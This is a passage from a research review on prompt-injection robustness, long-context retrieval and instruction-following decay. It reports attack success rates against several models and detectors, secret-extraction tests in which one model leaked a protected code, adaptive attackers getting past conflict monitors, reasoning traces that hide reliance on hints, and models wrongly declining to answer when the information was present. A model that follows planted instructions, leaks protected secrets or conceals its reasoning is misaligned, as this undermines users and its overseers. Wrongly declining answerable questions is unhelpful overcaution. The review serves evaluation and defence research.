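| Using a browser, attacks developed on an older model | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% |
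| Coding, trained attacker | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger trained attacker | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% |

The coding figures mostly reflect the behaviour of an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 comes with filters that pass requests to Opus 4.8 if they appear to involve hacking, and many of these tests set off the filters. Against the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 handled about 64 per cent of the requests. Given 40 scenarios with 200 attempts each, the attacks' success rate on those requests works out at nearly 90 per cent. No attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

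That zero is encouraging but hard to interpret. The filters had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking, so the remaining ones may have been easier to resist. Gray Swan had also trained its original attacker against earlier Claude models and used it unchanged on the new ones. It is unknown whether an attacker trained against Fable 5.1 itself would do better.

The combined rate still matters to users, because the product they get includes the filters and the older model. These are no longer the newest models. Fable 5.2 followed in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

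### Why fixed and adaptive tests disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from counting. Some figures give the chance that one attempt succeeds, and others the chance that at least one of several does. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then for k attempts:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In OpenAI's internal test, 0.21 per cent of injections succeeded against Astra. Gray Swan's figure of 8.5 per cent is higher partly because it allows 15 attempts. By the formula, it corresponds to a success rate of about 0.6 per cent per attempt, or somewhat more if some scenarios are easier to attack than others. The remaining difference may be because OpenAI used the same automated attacking system to train Astra and to generate its internal test.

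The scenarios do differ a great deal. If each attempt independently had a 9.26 per cent chance of success, 200 attempts would almost never all fail, yet the first coding attacker failed on every attempt in 9 of the 40 scenarios. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, shows a similar pattern. VentureBeat reports that attacks on it in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time on a single attempt and 78.6 per cent of the time within 200. The formula would predict near certainty within 200 attempts.

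The other main reason is that a fixed collection contains only attacks that somebody has already found. Developers can train their models on similar attacks, and a model may then do well by recognising them. An adaptive attacker looks for whatever still works. Anthropic therefore warns that fixed tests can give a false sense of security. Its adaptive tests tend to overstate the risk, because the attacker practises on the same scenarios used in the test and gets 200 attempts at each. Real attackers seldom know the target system that well, and repeated attempts make them easier to detect.

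The choice of attacker can even change which model looks safer:

| Successful coding attacks, with reasoning and no injection safeguards | First attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% |

Opus 5 was more robust than Fable 5 against the first attacker but slightly less robust against the second. Reasoning had no consistent effect either. With reasoning turned off, the stronger attacker's success rate doubled to 40.30 per cent against Sonnet 5 but fell to 84.94 per cent against Opus 5.

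Ye and colleagues would predict Opus 5's rise from under 3 to over 90 per cent if the model recognises familiar attacks but doesn't reliably track where text comes from. The rise doesn't establish that explanation, because an attacker with enough practice will exploit any kind of weakness. The test also doesn't record whether the model misidentified the source of the instructions or identified it correctly and followed them anyway.

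Anthropic's added safeguard is a separate detector that inspects the results tools return and flags anything that looks like an instruction before the model acts on it. Because the detector examines only outside material, it doesn't have to distinguish planted instructions from the user's real requests. It cut the stronger attacker's success rate per attempt against Opus 5 from 90.93 to 18.21 per cent. Even with the detector, the attacker succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios when given 200 attempts at each.

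## Is it length or competing content that ruins retrieval?

Unlike a planted order, which causes harm when a model follows it, an outdated value contains no instruction. To report the current door code, a model only has to find the latest of several entries and copy it. Models often fail at this task, called retrieval, in long contexts. One possible reason is dilution, in which the extra text leaves too little weight for the entry the model needs. Another is competition from similar entries, which the model may mistake for the right one. Long documents usually contain more filler and more similar entries, so ordinary long-context tests can't separate the two explanations.

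### Dilution and competition in the softmax formula

Length and competing content can each ruin retrieval, because softmax divides a fixed total of attention weight among the tokens. Suppose the target, the token the model needs, has a score of 8. Among 10,000 filler tokens that each score 0, it gets exp(8) ÷ (exp(8) + 10,000), or about 0.23 of the weight. With no filler but three competing tokens that also score 8, it gets 0.25. Three competing tokens therefore take away about as much weight as 10,000 filler tokens.

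The two cases differ once the model makes its scores more extreme, which training can teach it to do:

| Target's share of the weight | Scores as above | All scores 1.5 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 fillers | 0.23 | 0.94 |
| 3 rivals | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 fillers and 3 rivals | 0.14 | 0.25 |

Larger scores nearly cure the dilution but do nothing about the rivals. To beat those, the model needs a cue that raises the target's score above theirs, such as its later position. If n other tokens all score g points below the target, then:

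weight of the target = 1 ÷ (1 + n × exp(−g))

A lead of 3 points gives the target 87 per cent of the weight against three rivals, but only 5 per cent against 399.

This is a toy calculation for a single attention head, one of the parallel attention operations in a layer. Real scores vary, other heads can make up for one that fails, and a share of the attention weight is not the probability of a right answer. The calculation also treats length only as extra tokens, but some experiments suggest that length does harm in other ways.

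### Up to 400 values for one item

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, adapted a test of proactive interference from psychology. A model reads a stream of entries, each of which gives a new value to one of up to 46 keys, and must then report the last value of each key. The keys are categories, and the values are words that belong to them. A miniature version looks like this:

> tools: plunger; landform: moraine; tools: ruler; landform: valley; tools: hammer; landform: dune

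The right answers are "hammer" and "dune". In the main experiment, each of the 46 keys received between 3 and 400 values in shuffled order, so the longest streams had 18,400 entries.

Accuracy fell log-linearly, dropping by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the number of values doubled. This pattern held in models with 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters. Medium-sized models started with perfect accuracy, but all except one had fallen to 0 per cent by 400 values. The largest models declined more slowly and were still fairly accurate at that point, so the claim that accuracy declines towards zero in every model is partly a projection. In earlier experiments that Wang and Sun cite, people's accuracy levelled off as outdated values accumulated.

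Most of the wrong answers suggest that competing content interferes with retrieval. With few updates, models that made an error usually gave a value from just before the last one. With more updates, they gave much earlier values. At the highest loads, they still often returned some of the earliest values, but they also gave more and more words that had never appeared in the stream, which competition explains less well.

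The order of the entries mattered as well as their number. When the updates came in strict sequence instead of shuffled, accuracy stayed almost perfect up to a certain number of updates and then collapsed to nearly zero. Within a model family, larger models handled more updates before this happened. An orderly stream probably makes the last value of each key easier to pick out, which would help the target outweigh competing values through more updates. The toy calculation doesn't explain why the collapse was so sudden.

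### What the fixed-length test controls

Adding updates also makes the stream longer, so the main experiment can't rule out length as the cause. Wang and Sun therefore fixed the stream at 46 keys with 125 or 350 values each and varied how many keys the model had to report. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it had to report two keys, but scored below 5 per cent when it had to report all 46.

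Neither length nor the number of outdated values per key can explain that difference, because both stayed the same while the number of answers changed. With only two keys to report, the model found the right values even though each key had at least 124 outdated ones. Wang and Sun believe that the keys compete for a limited capacity to resist interference. Another possibility is that accuracy declines as a model's own answers accumulate, which may also have happened with the long lists of coloured words.

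In a further experiment, the stream contained only the keys that the model had to report. For two keys with 125 values each, that made 250 entries, while the fixed-length version had 5,750, or 23 times as many. Accuracy differed only slightly between the two, so at least in this task, adding a large amount of text about other keys did little harm.

A cleaner test of competition would replace some of the outdated values with unrelated entries while holding the length and the number of questions constant. The lookup test by Ghaffari and colleagues, in which records of the same format harmed retrieval the most, came close.

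Wang and Sun also summarised each model's resistance to interference as the area under its accuracy curve. Across 30 open models, model size predicted this score (p = 0.005), but the context window, the maximum amount of text that a model accepts, did not (p = 0.886). Size and window together explained only 26 per cent of the variation in the score. A large window therefore doesn't guarantee resistance to interference. This doesn't show that long texts are harmless, because the size of a model's window is not the length of the text it was given in the tests.

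In another variation, each key had 20 values, and the researchers made each value longer by joining several words together. With ten words per value, every model scored below 40 per cent. Wang and Sun conclude that a single limited resource explains the effects of more updates, more keys and longer values. But a ten-word value is also harder to copy exactly, and curves of similar shape can have different causes.

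### Telling a model to forget

People can discard information when told to. To test whether models can do the same, Wang and Sun inserted notes into the stream, such as an instruction to forget all previous updates to a key. At 100 updates per key, the notes improved accuracy by less than 10 percentage points. The errors then clustered on the values just before the note, so the note may have made the model more likely to return values it was supposed to forget.

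Models could state that the answer was at the end of the stream, but this did not make them better at reporting it. Reasoning traces improved retrieval in only one of four pairs of models, although the reasoning versions ran out of space at around 100 updates or fewer.

A fake conversation worked much better. The researchers interrupted the stream with a question about the current values and an invented answer from the assistant, then continued the entries in a new user message. With this interruption, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it normally did at 30 to 45. The models could evidently give old entries less influence when the layout suggested an earlier task was over. Simply asking them to do so had much less effect, so part of the problem seems to be acting on the instruction.

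### Reciting the evidence and still getting it wrong

Length can also hurt performance when nothing in the context could be confused with the answer. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) split short problems into evidence and a question and put filler between them. They separately checked whether a model could recite the evidence and the question word for word. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B recited 97 per cent of the multiple-choice problems exactly, the same share as without the essays, but its accuracy at answering them fell from 63 to 39 per cent.

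In one of their examples of such an error, a model had to find x3, given that x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 plus 46. With 25,000 spaces inserted before the question, the model worked out that x2 was 100, then wrote that it didn't have the value of x2 and couldn't answer.

Du and colleagues then made the filler progressively emptier. The table shows how many percentage points Llama-3.1-8B lost with 30,000 tokens of each kind:

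| Type and position of filler | Adding 3 of 50 listed numbers | School mathematics | Multiple choice | Writing code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays between evidence and question | 85.0 | 12.3 | 24.2 | 47.6 |
| Spaces between evidence and question | 48.0 | 7.0 | 20.2 | 31.7 |
| Spaces before both | 20.0 | 7.1 | 19.4 | 18.3 |
| Masked tokens between evidence and question | 50.0 | 19.6 | 21.1 | 50.0 |

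Masking hides the filler from attention, so all the weight goes to the evidence and the question, as it does in a short prompt. Dilution therefore can't explain this loss. The remaining explanation is distance, since a transformer also uses each token's position, and the masked filler still leaves the evidence unusually far from the question. Du and colleagues suspect that the model learned a positional bias in training.

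However, distance can't explain the loss when the spaces come before both the evidence and the question, because the two are then adjacent. The spaces were visible in that condition and could have drawn some of the model's attention. Length therefore seems to do harm in at least two ways, and both could affect an instruction that later turns push further back. Some of the loss from masking may be artificial, since models don't normally process inputs with a gap of 30,000 masked positions. That could be why masking sometimes hurt performance more than visible spaces did.

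The larger commercial models mostly did much better. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost at most 7 points on any of the four tasks, and Gemini 2.0 lost at most 4 and improved on school mathematics. A Claude model was the exception, falling from 82 to 15 per cent on multiple choice. Guessing would give 25 per cent, so the model may often have failed to choose any of the options.

As a remedy, Du and colleagues had the model copy out the relevant evidence and then solve the problem in a new prompt that contained only the copy. On school mathematics with 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral-7B's score from 35.5 to 66.7 per cent. The remedy depends on copying the right evidence, so it would not help a model that picked out an outdated value.

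### The same needle in longer texts

In a needle-in-a-haystack test, a model must answer a question about one fact, the needle, hidden in a long text. In an influential early study, *Lost in the Middle*, Liu and colleagues found that models used facts near the beginning or end of a text better than facts in the middle. That is no longer a general rule. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models with the needle at 11 positions and found no notable effect of position.

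Length still mattered. Chroma, a retrieval software company, kept each question and needle the same and varied only the amount of surrounding text, taken from essays or scientific papers. Accuracy fell as the text grew, and it fell faster when the needle was less similar in meaning to the question. The better models handled even the less similar pairs in short texts, so the pairs themselves were not too difficult.

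Adding competing sentences made retrieval worse. One needle reported a college classmate's best writing tip, which was to write every week. The rival sentences gave a professor's tip, a high school classmate's tip, the college classmate's worst advice, and advice the writer no longer considered the best. One rival reduced accuracy, all four reduced it further, and the harm grew with the length of the text. The toy calculation predicts that the harm would shrink with length, because a target that already shares the weight with 10,000 fillers loses less of it to three rivals. Long texts may therefore also make it harder for a model to tell a needle from its rivals.

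All 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding irrelevant text than when it left them in order. Length can't explain this, since both versions contained the same sentences. Coherent passages may attract more attention weight than disconnected sentences, but Chroma did not examine the models' internals.

Chroma also asked models 306 questions about chat histories, once with the full history (about 113,000 tokens) and once with only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). Every model did better with the short version. The gap was largest for Claude models, which often declined to answer. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, replied that the history did not give the dates it needed, although the dates were there. This comparison does not separate the effect of length from the effect of any similar content in the histories. Without reasoning, though, models generally did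 best on questions about information that had changed during the conversation. A few outdated values in an ordinary chat seem to cause far less trouble than hundreds in a stream.

### Facts spread through a novel

Position still matters for some models when there are several facts to find. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) filled each model's context window with Honoré de Balzac's fiction and inserted ten invented facts. For each model, they kept the length constant and changed only where the facts appeared.

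| Facts found (%) | Spread evenly | Mostly near the two ends | Mostly near the middle | Tightly clustered in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash (1 million tokens) | 90 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 (128,000 tokens) | 100 | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| GPT-5-mini (272,000 tokens) | 100 | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (175,000 tokens) | 30 | 40 | 0 | 50 |

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call the failures "distributional collapse" and attribute them to facts being scattered. GPT-5-mini showed nearly the reverse. It found every fact when the facts were spread evenly and none when they were close together in the middle.

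Each figure also rests on only ten facts. The researchers report that the difference between GPT-5-mini's 100 and 0 per cent is highly significant, but their test treats the ten answers as independent. The model gave all its answers in one reply, so a single failure may explain all ten wrong answers. It made nothing up about facts that were absent from the text, which is consistent with answering "not mentioned" to every question.

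An extra instruction not to make anything up increased this kind of error. When the facts were all in one paragraph and the context was full, the instruction cut the share of facts that GPT-5-mini found from 89 to 72 per cent. In the same test, Gemini-2.5-flash found 99 per cent without the instruction and 97 per cent with it. A million tokens of fiction barely affected Gemini's ability to find plainly stated facts, so length alone does not necessarily ruin retrieval.

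### What do near-perfect needle scores measure?

Developers now often report results on a harder test called MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution). The context is a long artificial conversation in which the user makes several nearly identical requests, and the model must reproduce one particular response. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* gives the example "Return the 2nd poem about tapirs". The eight-needle version contains eight similar, competing items.

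MRCR is therefore mainly a test of competition. But the number of needles stays at eight as the conversation grows, so a drop in score from shorter to longer conversations shows how much length adds to the difficulty.

| Eight-needle MRCR score (%) | 256,000 tokens | 256,000 to 512,000 | 512,000 to 1 million | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9 | – | – | 78.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2 | – | – | 32.2 |
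| GPT-5.4 | 79.3 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 91.5 | 73.8 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 100.0 | 96.3 | – |

The Claude scores come from longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, the GPT-5.4 score from thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, and the last two rows from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The companies' scores are only roughly comparable, partly because OpenAI used the best result at any level of reasoning effort.

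GPT-5.6 Sol lost almost 18 points as the conversations grew, while the number of competing items stayed the same. This agrees with the finding in *Context Rot* that length makes similar content more harmful. Astra lost fewer than 4 points. The blogger Simon Willison suggests that OpenAI may have overcome one of the persistent problems with long contexts.

That may well be true for small numbers of competing items. But eight needles are far fewer than the 400 values per key in *Unable to Forget*, and those experiments ended in May 2025. Running Astra on the same streams of updates would be informative.

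Opus 4.7 did much worse at this than the older Opus 4.6, even though both accept a million tokens. thezvi suggests that Opus 4.6 relied on a very large reasoning budget that Opus 4.7 does not support. If so, long reasoning can help a model choose among eight competing items, although it rarely helped with the much larger numbers of outdated values. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) also found that models with the same million-token window differed widely on MRCR.

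Another common test, Graphwalks, is less useful for separating the explanations. It gives the model a network of nodes with random-looking names and asks it to trace connections from one of them. Chroma points out that a longer context contains a larger network, so the task itself gets harder. According to Agentpedia, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 on the tracing task at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million. But it scored 97.5 at a million tokens on a simpler version, which only asks for the nodes that point directly to a given one. The drop on the tracing task therefore apparently came mostly from the difficulty of following several connections in a row, rather than of finding entries.

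Even the best models have trouble combining information scattered across realistic documents. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* tests reasoning over long, fragmented medical records like those in insurance claims. Claude Fable 5.2 led with a pass rate of 43.9 per cent, and Astra reached 41.7 per cent despite its near-perfect MRCR scores. These results don't show how much of the difficulty comes from length, because the cases might be almost as hard with only the relevant pages.

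## Why do instructions lose force as the context grows?

To follow an instruction from the start of a conversation, a model has to find it again later, so anything that makes retrieval harder could also make instructions fail. The model then has to determine whether the instruction still applies and write an answer that complies with it. When a model breaks an early rule after a long conversation, the answer alone doesn't show which of these steps failed.

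### Missing a rule, misjudging it or failing to carry it out

In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) use the reasoning trace to locate the failure. They sort violations by the earliest stage that broke:

- **Instruction identification:** the trace omits or misstates a relevant instruction.
- **Conflict resolution:** the trace covers the relevant instructions but lets the wrong one win, for example because the model mistakes who gave it, as in role confusion.
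- **Response realisation:** the trace reaches the right decision, but the answer departs from it.

Identifying instructions takes judgement as well as memory, because the same text can be an instruction in one context and not in another. Suppose an email asks when a company will release its next model. If the user wants a summary of new emails, the model only has to report the question. If the user wants the model to reply to the emails, the question becomes a request for information, which may conflict with a system prompt that forbids sharing project details.

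For their main test, Kariyappa and Suh took conflicts from an existing benchmark, IHEval, in which the system prompt sets a rule and the user later asks for something that breaks it. They inserted 0, 4 or 8 harmless turns between the rule and the request. Each turn was a user message and a reply from an unrelated chat dataset. They tested each distance on 541 rule-following conflicts, about things such as capital letters or forbidden words, and 1,860 safety conflicts, in which the user tried to extract a secret or gain access. A program checked the answers, and a language model then read the traces behind the violations and identified the stage that failed.

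Violations generally became more common with distance, especially on the rule-following tasks. With no inserted turns, most of the failures of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on these tasks were in conflict resolution, but identification failures made up a growing share as the distance increased. Google's Gemma-4-31B also shifted towards identification failures, though it broke relatively few rules overall.

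Safety conflicts produced a different pattern. Gemma rarely failed at any distance, while Qwen failed more often, mainly at conflict resolution. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed slightly more often as the distance grew, mostly at realisation, the type of failure that most resembles a Stroop error. In one such failure, the system prompt contained a secret access code and an instruction never to include it in a response. The user asked for pseudocode describing the system prompt. The trace included the rule that the code must not appear, but the pseudocode contained it.

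### An order to answer only in English

A simpler test of Gemma produced a much larger effect. The system prompt had ten sentences of general guidance, including "Only respond in English." After some harmless turns, the user asked the model to rewrite its previous response in French. Gemma kept to English 61.7 per cent of the time after one harmless turn and never after eight.

Kariyappa and Suh also asked Gemma whether the user's latest message conflicted with a higher-priority instruction and, separately, whether the answer it had just given violated one. Gemma was almost always right on both questions, even in the longest conversations. It could therefore still find the rule and recognise that it applied, at least when a question directed it to, but it failed to use the rule unprompted while carrying out the user's request. The models in *Unable to Forget* were similarly better at stating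 where the answer was than at reporting it.

The drop to zero is probably an extreme case. The same system prompt told Gemma to answer the user's request directly, which favours French, and compliance was already poor after a single turn. Gemma also did much better on the 541 rule-following conflicts.

### The same distance without a rival request

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested the same Gemma model in conversations of up to 25 turns in which nobody asked it to break a rule. The model investigated a simulated software fault. At the second turn, it read a file of eight rules. Three required something, such as an incident number, and five forbade something, such as bullet points. At a later turn, the user asked for a detailed report, and Gamage checked whether it followed the rules.

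Gemma broke no rules in 178 trials. In another 185 trials, the context also contained about 10,000 tokens describing irrelevant software tools, and Gemma broke a rule twice. The rules and conversations differ from those in the language test, so the comparison is rough. Still, Gemma almost never broke a rule over 25 turns without a rival request, while its compliance fell to zero over eight turns with a rival request. For this model, distance seems to reduce compliance mainly when another request conflicts with the instruction.

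Some other models got worse even without a rival request. The table gives results for Mistral Large 3 without the extra tools.

| Reports that kept the rule (%) | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Never write "however" | 100 | 90 | 97 | 100 |
| No code blocks | 100 | 93 | 77 | 53 |
| No bullet points | 73 | 53 | 33 | 20 |

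Gamage concludes that prohibitions decay while requirements persist. These figures suggest a narrower conclusion, because models mostly kept following the prohibition on "however". The prohibitions that failed were on things models habitually use in technical reports, so the strength of the habit may matter more than whether the rule is a prohibition. Models didn't always follow requirements either. Qwen 3.5 had to end every response with a particular tag, but did so in fewer than half of its reports at every depth.

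Gamage attributes the decline to dilution of attention, but one of the control experiments suggests another cause. It replaced the tool descriptions with neutral text of at least the same length. The neutral text accounted for only 38 per cent of the harm from the tools in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none of it in Llama 3.3 70B. If the number of tokens were the main problem, the neutral text should have done about as much harm as the descriptions. The control did not include Mistral, so the cause of the decline in the table is still unknown.

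*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) tested seven newer models and found that distance from an instruction made almost no difference, on average, to whether they followed it. Each model was given a standing rule, such as to answer in exactly three bullet points, and then asked related questions that made the rule awkward to keep. Models both answered the question and kept the rule in 90.9 per cent of cases at turn 3 and 90.0 per cent at turn 12. Gemini-3.1-Pro accounted for 47 of the 79 failures, and its success rate fell from 64 to 54 per cent.

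In 70 of the 79 failures, the model could still restate the rule when asked, much as Gemma could still detect the conflict. Such a failure doesn't always mean that the rule had lost its force. In a follow-up with 50-turn conversations, six models could restate every numerical rule but followed only 79 per cent of them. All five failures involved counting something within the response, which may be difficult for a model in any conversation.

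### Having the model check itself

Since Gemma could spot the conflict when asked, Kariyappa and Suh built two safeguards around that question. Neither requires further training.

With the parallel input monitor, a second run of the same model checks the conversation for conflicts while the main run starts to answer. If the monitor finds one, the system discards the answer, adds a warning about the conflict, and starts again. With the sequential output monitor, the model finishes a draft, checks it for violations, and rewrites it if necessary. This can also catch realisation failures. On harmless requests, the parallel monitor increased Gemma's median response time by 17 per cent and the sequential one by 48 per cent.

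On rule-following tasks, the sequential monitor reduced violations by 81 to 99 per cent in Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3. The parallel monitor helped somewhat less. Even a fixed reminder to follow the instruction hierarchy cut violations sharply. The reminder did not repeat the rule, so it probably worked by making the model look for one.

The monitors' accuracy varied by model. A false alarm here is a warning about a conversation that contained no real conflict.

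| Task and model | Conflicts detected, parallel (%) | False alarms, parallel (%) | Conflicts detected, sequential (%) | False alarms, sequential (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-following: Gemma-4-31B | 99.6 | 0.2 | 97.6 | 0.0 |
| Rule-following: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.2 | 12.2 | 88.7 | 13.9 |
| Rule-following: GPT-5.3 | 99.4 | 2.4 | 96.7 | 0.0 |
| Safety: Gemma-4-31B | 96.1 | 0.1 | 94.0 | 0.0 |
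| Safety: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.3 | 0.4 | 73.5 | 20.8 |
| Safety: GPT-5.3 | 93.0 | 0.1 | 90.9 | 0.0 |

Claude's safety violations were the hardest to remove, partly because its monitor often accepted refusals that quoted the protected phrase.

The monitors were also less effective against an attacker that revised its request after each failure, for up to eight attempts. The parallel monitor cut the success rate of attacks on Gemma by 56 per cent and on GPT-5.3 by 45 per cent, and the sequential monitor cut it by 49 and 30 per cent respectively. In almost all the attacks that still succeeded against the parallel monitor, it had detected the conflict, so a model can evidently detect a conflict, receive a warning about it, and still follow the wrong instruction.

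### How far to trust the reasoning trace

Kariyappa and Suh treat the trace as fallible evidence of what went wrong. Identification failures are the least certain, because they are inferred from an omission, and models often leave out what influenced them. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models that relied on a hint acknowledged it less than 20 per cent of the time. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. Analysis of the model's internals showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value that would lead to 4. Presumably a model can also register a rule without mentioning it and then break the rule for some other reason.

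The classification method adds to the uncertainty. Kariyappa and Suh define overlooking a conflict between two instructions as a failure of conflict resolution, but their labelling procedure counted it as an identification failure. Part of the shift towards identification failures in longer conversations may therefore come from traces that refer to both instructions but not to the conflict between them.

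A realisation failure is identified from something the trace does contain, so it is better evidence that the model had worked out the right decision. But the decision in the trace may not be what determined the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that nine open models often kept reasoning after they had settled on an answer. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined 697 traces that accompanied wrong answers to counting problems and found that in 434 of them the visible reasoning could not have produced the answer. The paper also notes that some providers show only a summary of the trace, so a rule missing from the summary may have been in the original.

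Traces can still be informative, since *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that they tend to be faithful when the model needs the reasoning to do the task. It is unclear, though, how often keeping a simple rule requires reasoning. The monitors provide stronger evidence than the traces because they change the model's input. When they pointed out the conflict, most of the violations disappeared, and the remaining ones shifted towards realisation. This is what we would expect if the models had often overlooked the conflict.

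### Too many rules at once

Long conversations also accumulate instructions, and a model may struggle with how many there are rather than how far back they appear. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules. Five rules, such as a word-count range and a fixed number of paragraphs, were always present. Each of the others required or forbade a particular word.

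| Essays that followed every rule (%) | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

With 120 or 160 rules, no model produced a perfect essay. This is partly because small failure rates compound when an essay has to follow every rule, as they did with the five criteria in DistractionIF. However, if failures are independent, Sonnet 5's rate of 93.8 per cent perfect essays with ten rules implies that it followed each rule about 99.4 per cent of the time. At that rate, about 60 per cent of its essays would still be perfect with 80 rules, but none were. Either it followed individual rules less often when there were more of them, or its failures were spread across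 more essays than chance would predict. It may still have kept track of the rules, because fitting dozens of required words into a short essay is harder than fitting in a few.

The format of the rules made no consistent difference, whether Eliav wrote them as plain text, prose, a table, or markdown with headings and bullet points. Moving 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku, lowered it by 8.7 for Gemini Flash, and had no detectable effect on Sonnet 5.

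Each turn that Kariyappa and Suh inserted contained its own request, so the number of instructions in the context rose along with the distance. But the model had already dealt with those requests, and eight finished requests probably burden it much less than dozens of rules that all still apply.

### Earlier replies as examples to copy

A model may also continue a pattern set by its own earlier replies, as with the long lists of coloured words. Liu, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *IHDec*, using conversations where the user had contradicted the system prompt. They replaced the model's earlier replies with either a neutral sentence offering help or replies that GPT-4o had written to a version of the user's message without the contradiction. Both replacements increased compliance with the system prompt, and the GPT-4o replies increased it more. Some of the neutral sentence's benefit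 could come from shortening the context, but this is less likely for the GPT-4o replies, which were full answers.

The same problem may affect Kariyappa and Suh's main test. Their inserted replies came from another dataset, so they weren't written to follow the system prompt. If the rule was to write only in capital letters, each of the eight ordinary replies showed the model an example of breaking it. Inserting replies that followed the rule would show how much of the decline is due to distance.

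Copying at this level can't explain the English test. The inserted replies were presumably in English, so they should have made it easier for Gemma to stay in English. A broader pattern might still have contributed, because the assistant did what the user asked in each of those turns.

Liu and colleagues also considered whether the user's messages win simply because they come last. They measured the influence of each role, R, by removing its text and recording how much the model's probabilities for the next token changed:

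influence of R = JSD(P with the full context, P without R)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. In conversations where the model broke the system prompt's rules, the user's text had more influence by this measure than the system prompt, even when the researchers moved the system prompt to the end. Recency is therefore not the whole explanation. But the user's text also contains the task itself, such as the subject of an essay, so removing it would change the next token a lot whether or not the model gave it too much authority.

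These experiments used small open models, and increasing model size alone did not improve scores. Four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters all scored between 12 and 13 per cent on conflicts of this kind.

### Instruction files for coding agents

Developers who use coding agents often keep standing instructions in a file that the agent reads at the start of each session. A common worry is that the agent will follow these instructions less reliably if the file is long or badly organised. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested this in 1,650 sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, mostly using Claude Sonnet 4.6. One instruction in the file was to begin every new or modified function with the comment "// @tracked". Without the file, the agent never added this comment.

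None of the four features that McMillan varied had a detectable effect:

- **Size:** the agent added the comment to 60 to 68 per cent of functions, with no clear trend as the file grew from 25 to 500 lines.
- **Position:** compliance was 68 per cent with the instruction at the top of the file and 62 per cent at the bottom, a difference that did not survive correction for multiple comparisons.
- **Number of files:** spreading other guidance over several files made no clear difference.
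- **Conflict:** compliance was 64 per cent whether or not a second file told the agent to keep such comments out of functions.

The evidence for no effect is stronger for size and conflict. In a Bayesian analysis, the data favoured no effect by about 10 to 1 for size and 19 to 1 for conflict. The results for position and number of files don't rule out effects of up to about 6 percentage points. Even 500 lines is short compared with the contexts in most retrieval tests, so much longer files could still do harm. The conflict result also shows that a rival instruction doesn't always weaken the original. The rival in this study was a general rule in another file, whereas for Gemma it was a direct request in the user's latest message.

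Within a session, the odds that the agent added the comment fell by an average of 5.6 per cent with each further function it wrote. At that rate, a 75 per cent chance of compliance would fall to about 63 per cent after ten more functions. McMillan had not planned to test for this pattern and found it while analysing the data. It also varied by task. The odds fell by about 17 per cent per function when the agent built an analytics page, but showed no overall decline when it added a login system.

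Copying could contribute to this decline, since each function without the comment becomes an example for the next. But after the first omission the agent still added the comment to 55 per cent of functions, so any such effect is only partial. Compliance was lowest, at 45 per cent, when the agent had to reorganise existing code. That code contained many functions without the comment, which may have encouraged the agent to leave it out, but the task also differed from the others in several other ways.

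## Do the failures share a mechanism inside the model?

When a model's answer doesn't show why it failed, researchers can sometimes find out by changing the model's internal activity and checking whether the answer changes. If switching off the same few components helped a model ignore irrelevant sentences, outdated values and planted instructions, these failures would probably share a cause. So far, researchers have mostly studied one kind of failure at a time, in different models and with different ways of choosing components.

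### Switching off an attention head

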